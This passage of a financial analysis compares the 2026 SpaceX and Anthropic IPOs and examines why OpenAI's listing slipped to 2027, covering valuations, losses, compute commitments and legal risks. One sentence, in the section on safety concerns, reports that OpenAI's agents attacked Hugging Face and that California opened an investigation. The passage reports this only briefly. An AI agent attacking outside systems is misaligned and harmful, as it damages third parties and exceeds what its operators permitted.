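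Investors bought the shares anyway. Axios put the valuation that SpaceX was seeking at $1.75 trillion, about 94 times its 2025 revenue.

The SpaceX listing shows that public investors will finance an AI business with worse margins than OpenAI's when a profitable business comes with it. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials* describes Starlink as effectively subsidising xAI, and OpenAI has no equivalent business. Axios also attributed part of the demand to investors' "servility to Musk", which would not help OpenAI.

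### Anthropic's offering and first weeks of trading

Anthropic is much more like OpenAI than SpaceX is, since it sells little besides AI. It published its S-1 on 26 October. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Demand allowed it to raise both figures, and it sold about 980 million shares at $83, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Stan calls this the largest IPO on record.

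Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50, 34 per cent above the IPO price, and closed at just over $97, 17 per cent above it. Major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows that day because investors were worried about AI. Anthropic had found buyers in a poor market, but anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13 per cent by the close.

The shares then fell for three days and touched $73.85, 11 per cent below the IPO price. They recovered to $106.45 by 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026) and reached an intraday high of $123.18 on 3 December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). By 8 December they were about 20 per cent above the first day's close, or roughly $116 (Moadel, *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November*, 2026).

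The company's accounts did not change enough in two weeks to explain a two-thirds rise from the lowest price to the highest. AiSeek links the recovery to speculation that Anthropic was about to announce a breakthrough against a strong form of encryption. The December price is therefore weak evidence that investors had studied the company's commitments and grown comfortable with them. The $83 price is better evidence, because large investors had the prospectus when they agreed to it.

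Both prices also depended on a small supply of shares. Anthropic sold between 5 and 6 per cent of the company and SpaceX about 4 per cent. Altman said in the week of Anthropic's debut that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Supply will grow when Anthropic's post-IPO lock-up ends and existing shareholders can sell. If they sold a tenth of their holdings, about 1.7 billion shares would reach the market, far more than in the IPO. A lock-up of the customary 180 days would end in mid-May 2027, during the period when OpenAI expects to list.

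### Why reports valued Anthropic at both $905 billion and $2 trillion

Moadel put Anthropic's market value near $905 billion on 8 December. Headlines on its first day of trading had put it at $1.5 trillion, even though the shares were cheaper then. The figures differ because the reports used different numbers of shares.

Dividing $905 billion by $116 gives about 7.8 billion shares. AiSeek cites a valuation of $1.4 trillion at the top of the $70 to $78 range, which implies about 18 billion shares.

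| Share price | Value of 7.8 billion shares | Value of 18 billion shares |
|---|---|---|
| $83 (IPO) | $647 billion | $1.49 trillion |
| $97 (first close) | $757 billion | $1.75 trillion |
| About $116 (8 December) | $905 billion | $2.09 trillion |

The larger count is probably fully diluted, meaning it includes shares Anthropic has yet to issue, such as those it owes to staff and to holders of notes that convert into shares. The smaller count may cover only Class A, the shares that trade on Nasdaq. Anthropic also has Class N shares, which carry no votes and belong mainly to its business partners. These have the same claim on profits as Class A, so omitting them understates the company's market value. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* mixed two counts on the first day. It showed 7.58 billion shares and a market value of $1.27 trillion, but at the $96 price it displayed,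 that value would have required about 13 billion shares.

Valuations in private funding rounds usually count every share, so the larger figure is the one comparable to OpenAI's $1.25 trillion. Based on 18 billion shares, Anthropic was worth more than twice its last private valuation of $965 billion, but using Moadel's $905 billion figure would make it appear to have lost value.

### How Anthropic disclosed its losses

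Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times its revenue, but its operating loss was about $1.3 billion. Most of the difference was a charge for the rising value of notes that investors could convert into shares. OpenAI's 2025 accounts included a similar charge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the notes already converted in practice. Investors' response to Anthropic suggests that they will disregard such a charge if it is reported separately and they expect it to end.

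Anthropic left its third-quarter accounts out of its first public filing and added them a week later, on 2 November. They show an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

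Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice, which cost much more than capacity under long contracts. If long contracts cost a third less, using them would have saved $1.7 billion and turned the operating loss into a $1.1 billion profit. Reserving too little capacity in advance can therefore be expensive, which supports OpenAI's case for ordering early.

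Before the accounts came out, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the quarter was 11 per cent. The filing gives 15 per cent. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) explains that the filing's figure excludes $1.07 billion of share pay and $1.96 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity. With those costs included, the margin was -3 per cent.

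### Commitments of $895 billion and customers who can leave

In its first filing, Anthropic disclosed at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases. It had promised $389.9 billion of that to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX, though either side could end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice. Chip leases raised the total to as much as $750 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic owes much of this money whether or not it uses the capacity.

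A week later the total was $895.4 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the amended figure covers purchases and leases signed before and after 30 September, spread over about two decades. *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments. Adding them would bring it to more than $1 trillion.

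Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. About 80 per cent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had $10.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, just over 2 per cent of its $475 billion in cloud purchase commitments. Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations.

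Investors saw all this and paid more than the top of the price range. This is the evidence from the two listings that bears most directly on OpenAI, because it shows that huge firm commitments do not by themselves prevent an IPO. However, Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. It also had $131 billion on hand out of the $141 billion it had raised, by Mowshowitz's count, and in the first half of the year its business brought in more cash than it used.

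### Legal risks and control of the company

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that the company's warnings to investors run to about 90 pages and include a warning that its products could pose an "existential risk to humanity". A warning that broad is hard to price, and investors can learn little from it about any one lawsuit.

Anthropic defended the way it acquired and used training data as fair use, but warned that it could be liable on a question new to the courts (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). It had already settled its largest copyright case for $1.5 billion, about 0.1 per cent of its value at the IPO. OpenAI has no such settlement with authors or with the New York Times.

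Anthropic also listed during a dispute with the Pentagon, which it disclosed as a risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* had noted that no company of Anthropic's size had gone public during such a federal court fight. The offering shows that a company can go public during a conflict with the government. But OpenAI faces other kinds of claims, from families seeking damages for deaths and from California, which wants a court to restrict how OpenAI tests its models. Anthropic was less exposed to claims of harm to individual users because it sells mainly to businesses.

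A restriction on testing could delay new models. In a milder case, AiSeek reports that Amodei said Anthropic would wait at least six weeks before starting the main training of its next model. Anthropic's shares rose at around the same time, so the delay did not scare investors off. But Anthropic had chosen the delay and could decide when to end it, whereas OpenAI would have no such control under a court order.

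Buyers of Anthropic's shares also accepted very little say in the company. The seven founders together hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the ordinary vote, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board. The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI's directors is therefore unlikely to deter many of these investors.

### OpenAI on the same measures

The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's valuation is based on its IPO price, and OpenAI's is the $1.25 trillion it sought from private investors in the autumn.

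| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | 49% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | -109% |
| Operating margin | -3% | about -135% |
| Pay in shares, as a share of revenue | 6% | 26% |
| Valuation divided by annualised quarterly revenue | 22 | 31 |
| Known computing commitments | $895 billion | $730 billion |
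| Commitments divided by annualised quarterly revenue | 13 | 18 |

Anthropic's total commitments include almost all its purchases and leases, while OpenAI's total includes only its cloud contracts, so a full list for OpenAI would widen the gap in the last row. OpenAI's contracts also generally fall due sooner, with several ending within five to eight years.

Dina notes that the two companies count partner sales differently, which may explain much of the apparent difference in price. If OpenAI's $10 billion would be about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, OpenAI's multiple falls from 31 to 22, the same as Anthropic's at the IPO. By December, Anthropic's multiple had risen to about 31.

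At Anthropic's IPO multiple, OpenAI would be worth $880 billion based on reported revenue, close to the March valuation, or $1.23 trillion based on adjusted revenue. By this measure, OpenAI's autumn price was not excessive.

Accounting explains much less of the gap in margins, since OpenAI's adjusted margin would still be -78 per cent under Anthropic's accounting method. Two companies with equal revenue multiples are equally priced only if a dollar of revenue will eventually produce the same profit at both and both need about the same amount of new capital to get there. OpenAI forecasts it will use $278 billion of cash by 2030.

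PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40 to 50 per cent and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to justify its $965 billion private valuation. With a gross margin below 35 per cent, it would be worth 70 to 81 per cent less. PitchBook put Anthropic's gross margin at about 44 per cent. OpenAI's was 39 per cent in the first quarter, before the July price cuts, so its margin has much less room to fall if the same thresholds apply. OpenAI forecasts revenue of $350 billion in 2030, near the bottom of PitchBook's range, but wants a valuation 30 per cent higher than Anthropic's.

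### Which of OpenAI's risks investors have accepted

Investors have accepted enormous paper losses from revaluing securities, and computing commitments many times larger than annual revenue. They have also accepted an AI business that loses two or three dollars for each dollar of sales, but only as a small part of SpaceX. Anthropic's operating loss was 3 cents per dollar of sales. Neither listing shows what the public would pay for a company whose only business is AI and which spends more than twice its revenue.

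The SpaceX listing only partly tested whether investors would meet OpenAI's need for more money. SpaceX was using cash quickly when it listed, and investors gave it $75 billion. OpenAI would have to sell shares repeatedly, at prices that would depend on the market at the time. Anthropic had no close equivalent to the legal risks that could damage OpenAI most, which are a court order limiting its testing or a growing number of injury claims.

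Two offerings in one year are also a small sample. Both companies sold a few per cent of their shares when investors had hardly any other way to buy into a leading AI developer. By the time OpenAI listed, investors who wanted AI shares could already own the other two. A successful offering also shows only that investors accepted the company as a whole at a certain price. Anthropic's buyers may have disliked its commitments but paid $83 because its growth outweighed them. If it had been growing more slowly, the same commitments might have lowered the share price far more.

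## Why the listing moved to 2027

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, already expected a 2027 listing before the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that the company planned to list in the fourth quarter of that year, so OpenAI has ended up with her original date. The faster plan was still serious, and people inside and outside OpenAI have given several reasons for its failure, which the order of events helps to test.

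| Date | Expected listing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2027 | Friar's forecast, reported by Reuters |
| January 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Unnamed people |
| Early 2026 | Not in 2026 | Friar's private view, according to unnamed people |
| 10 June | "Within the next year" | Leaked message from Altman to staff |
| 25 June | Probably 2027 | Unnamed people in the internal discussions |
| 19 August | 2027, or sooner | Friar to staff, according to unnamed people |
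| 11 September | Not in 2026 | Altman, on the record |
| 4 November | 2027 | Brockman, on the record |
| 1 December | First half of 2027 | Financial Times report with unnamed sources |

### Doubts inside the company in the spring

The earliest explanation came in April, when the technology news site The Information reported that Friar had told colleagues OpenAI would not be ready in 2026 because it still had too much procedural and organisational work to do. Notebookcheck writes that she also questioned whether OpenAI needed to spend so heavily on servers and whether its slowing revenue growth could support that spending. Reuters could not verify the report. Zitron adds that Friar had not reported to Altman since August 2025, an unusual arrangement for a finance chief preparing a listing.

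On 27 April the Journal reported that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets. The company had also missed its goal of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Friar reportedly feared that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing contracts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027* reports that she also doubted the company could meet the reporting standards for a public company.

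Altman and Friar called the Journal's report "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". Their statement, as quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*, does not mention the listing date. PitchBook took the denial as a sign that the report was close to the truth, but companies deny false reports too. Friar's later conduct is better evidence for the report, because in August she gave staff the same listing year that she had reportedly favoured in private.

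The day after the Journal's report, PitchBook had forecast a listing in mid- to late 2027. It argued that investors would want several more quarters of good results before they believed that OpenAI's computing commitments could produce free cash flow. Gene Munster, whose investment firm owns a stake in OpenAI, thought people were reading too much into the missed targets. He pointed out that the Journal did not make clear whether OpenAI had missed its real forecasts or more ambitious goals (Roytburg, 2026, *OpenAI’s bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster*).

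### Holding out for $1 trillion

The faster plan remained in place for a few weeks despite these doubts. Lipschultz (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its draft filing on 8 June, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were still working on a listing as early as the autumn.

By 25 June OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027, three people involved in the discussions told the New York Times. 金融界's *SpaceX IPO后股价动荡 OpenAI倾向于推迟至明年上市* (2026) summarises their account. SpaceX's shares had fallen 24 per cent, from a high of $202 the week before to $153, and technology shares were falling generally. OpenAI's advisers warned that small investors might not be eager to buy its shares. They told the executives that OpenAI could wait until 2027 to list at $1 trillion or list sooner at a lower valuation. Altman reportedly refused to consider less than $1 trillion. OpenAI declined to comment.

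According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026), Bloomberg also linked the possible delay to volatile technology shares. The two newspapers' accounts agree, but both rely on anonymous sources.

A higher price would have helped existing shareholders less than the headline valuation suggests. If OpenAI had raised $100 billion at a valuation of $850 billion before the new money, buyers would have received 10.5 per cent of the company, compared with 9.1 per cent at $1 trillion. At the higher price, existing shareholders would have kept an extra 1.4 percentage points, worth about $16 billion. But investors who bought in March at $852 billion would have only broken even at the lower price and gained 17 per cent at the higher one, so Altman had a reason to care about the headline valuation even if OpenAI did not need the extra money.

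### Friar's flexibility and Altman's safety concerns

*OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that Friar told staff in August that the IPO was only "another fundraise" and that the $122 billion March round gave OpenAI flexibility over timing. The round made it possible for OpenAI to wait but doesn't explain why it wanted to. PYMNTS reports that Friar left open a listing in 2026 if the business "continues to inflect", which suggests that growth was one of the company's conditions.

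OpenAI's growth had been disappointing. Its revenue rose 18 per cent in the second quarter, while Anthropic's doubled to $11.6 billion. Senior staff were also leaving. 中财网's *OpenAI内部大会释放失落信号* (2026) reports that Simo resigned in July because of a chronic illness and that Dresser, the revenue chief, left in August after eight months. Simo's departure was especially awkward for a listing because the Journal had expected her to take over some of Altman's duties.

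On 11 September Altman gave a different reason, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Earlier that week Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) describes the calls to slow AI development that followed.

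The alarm over Coxon's resignation cannot have started the delay, because Friar had given staff the 2027 date three weeks earlier and OpenAI had been leaning towards it since June. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, accepts that the safety fears are valid but wonders whether executives find it easier to discuss a future apocalypse than present problems. But Altman also said that OpenAI would list when the business was ready.

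According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026), he had also written to staff in June that a delay could be an advantage if AI systems seemed likely to start improving themselves rapidly. The technology and the world might then change in surprising ways, he wrote, and OpenAI might have good reasons to be private. This message makes it less likely that he invented the safety explanation in September to hide a commercial problem, though his June argument was about OpenAI's freedom to act and did not depend on public alarm.

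Safety may still have ended the remaining chance of a 2026 listing. Anthropic began trading only 24 days after publishing its S-1, so in mid-September OpenAI probably still had time to list that year if the SEC's review was far enough along. Growth had also picked up, as Friar had hoped. On 8 September she told a Goldman Sachs conference that enterprise revenue had risen 32 per cent between June and July. If growth had been the only condition, OpenAI should have moved closer to a 2026 listing that month, but Altman ruled one out on 11 September.

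But Anthropic faced the same public alarm, over a researcher who had just left its staff, and listed ten weeks later. OpenAI had more to explain, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and California had opened a formal investigation in August. OpenAI would probably have had to describe both in an autumn prospectus, so a concern about safety could also have been a concern about legal disclosure. Altman did not connect the two in the remarks Fortune published.

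### Testing the explanations against the autumn

If price had been the only obstacle, OpenAI should have reconsidered a 2026 listing once investors valued it above $1 trillion. Investors reportedly offered to buy shares at a $1.2 trillion valuation in mid-September, about when Altman ruled out 2026. But a few private investors may pay more than the public would, so the offer did not guarantee a $1 trillion valuation on the stock market. OpenAI had also raised its own target by then. When its autumn round later fell short, it left part of the round unsold instead of cutting the price again, which fits the reports of Altman's stubbornness in June.

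Friar's argument about flexibility holds up for 2026 but less well for 2027. If OpenAI could have waited comfortably on its March funding, it would have had little need to seek another $30 billion within weeks of her remarks. Kitson reports that OpenAI wanted the new round partly as protection in case the 2027 listing slipped.

Kitson also reports that OpenAI hoped to finish the round before Anthropic listed, which supports the view that the two companies were competing for the same investors. Bloomberg had reported in June that OpenAI might list after Anthropic. But fear of a crowded market does not explain OpenAI's behaviour throughout the year. In January its executives worried that Anthropic would list first, and in November Altman said demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

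In November, according to Kitson, Brockman said he believed OpenAI would be ready in 2027, answered yes when asked whether it could list that year, and talked about business customers and the coding tool Codex. He did not make the listing depend on progress in safety, though OpenAI would probably have set such a condition if safety were the reason for the new date. His comments fit the explanation that the company was unprepared.

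The expected date also stayed in 2027 after AI shares fell in October and revenue then stalled, and by December OpenAI had narrowed it to the first half of that year. A company waiting only for a better price would more likely have pushed the date back. The $20 billion confusion over annualised revenue in October also made Friar's reported worries about public reporting look reasonable. However, OpenAI had audited accounts for 2025 and a draft S-1 by June, so any unfinished work was probably in its controls, forecasting and management.

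Incomplete preparation and Altman's $1 trillion condition most likely made 2027 the working date by late June. The March money let OpenAI wait, and the safety alarm at most removed the last chance of an earlier listing. This account is weakened by its reliance on anonymous sources for both Friar's private doubts and Altman's condition, since those sources may favour one side of the internal disagreement.

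### Whether the three obstacles prevented a listing

A risk prevents a listing if it leaves the company unable to sell its shares at any reasonable price. Most risks only lower the price, and the company may then choose to wait for a better one.

Among the lawsuits, only Musk's had a clear chance of preventing the listing, because he wanted to undo the restructuring. In April The Decoder named the case as one of the pressures on OpenAI before an IPO. OpenAI announced its draft filing three weeks after winning at trial, which suggests that the verdict allowed it to proceed. The shift to 2027 came after that, so Musk's suit cannot explain it. California sued in November, too late to have caused the delay, but a hearing on its request to restrict testing could disrupt a listing in spring 2027. The copyright and injury cases are more likely to lower the share price than to prevent the listing.

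Reports tie the delay most closely to computing commitments, which appear in the accounts of Friar's doubts and in PitchBook's forecast. *科技股拖累大盘，OpenAI或将IPO推迟至2027年* (杨, 2026) also lists data-centre spending among the pressures on OpenAI, along with slower ChatGPT user growth. The commitments gave OpenAI a reason to wait for higher revenue, which would make the bills look more affordable.

OpenAI's compute commitments also limit how long it can wait to list. PitchBook expected the Oracle contract alone to cost $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion of net revenue that OpenAI was then projecting for that year. OpenAI now forecasts about $105 billion, which would pay for the Oracle contract and leave about $45 billion for everything else. If revenue stayed at November's annual rate of $50 billion, it would not cover the contract.

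After a weak quarter, a company may want to delay its IPO until results improve, but if it is using up cash, it will eventually need the money an IPO would raise. PitchBook's *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait* predicted a delay despite its title. OpenAI's losses therefore affected the price and the timing, but no report suggests that they made a share sale impossible.

### What OpenAI gains and loses by waiting

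A listing in spring 2027 would let investors see audited results for 2026 before buying, which would help OpenAI only if those results are good. In early December its revenue was nearly 20 per cent below target, so the results might confirm investors' doubts.

Court decisions carry a similar risk. A favourable fair-use ruling in New York before the listing would remove one of the largest uncertainties about damages, but an unfavourable one could lower the price by more than the uncertainty does now. Most of the other large cases will probably still be undecided in June, so a delay of a few months will not settle OpenAI's legal position.

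OpenAI expects to use about $40 billion of cash in 2027. If it spends evenly, it will use $20 billion in the first half, as much as it hoped to raise in the autumn round. It would spend the money whether or not it listed, but until it lists, the cash must come from its reserves, lenders or private investors. With the $73 billion it held at the end of March, it can afford to wait six months. Waiting another year or two would be much riskier, because that money could run out as early as 2028 and private investors have become harder to persuade.

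Waiting also let Anthropic set the first public price for a large company that sells little besides AI. PitchBook had called this the main drawback of delay, because buyers would judge OpenAI by a standard it had not set. Anthropic's offering showed that the public would pay a high price for AI revenue, but it also gave investors a company with much smaller operating losses to compare with OpenAI. Faisal reports that Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion was well below the $2 trillion first expected, and that this made investors in OpenAI's private round more cautious.

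OpenAI said in June that some of what it wanted to do would be easier as a private company. Yet preparing for the IPO has already changed how it works. On 3 December Brockman told staff to judge projects by "time-discounted revenue", which gives more weight to money earned sooner. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he asked them to plan about six months ahead instead of two years, and explained that a public company would face more scrutiny of its results. He said OpenAI would still make some long-term bets, such as using AI to develop drugs.
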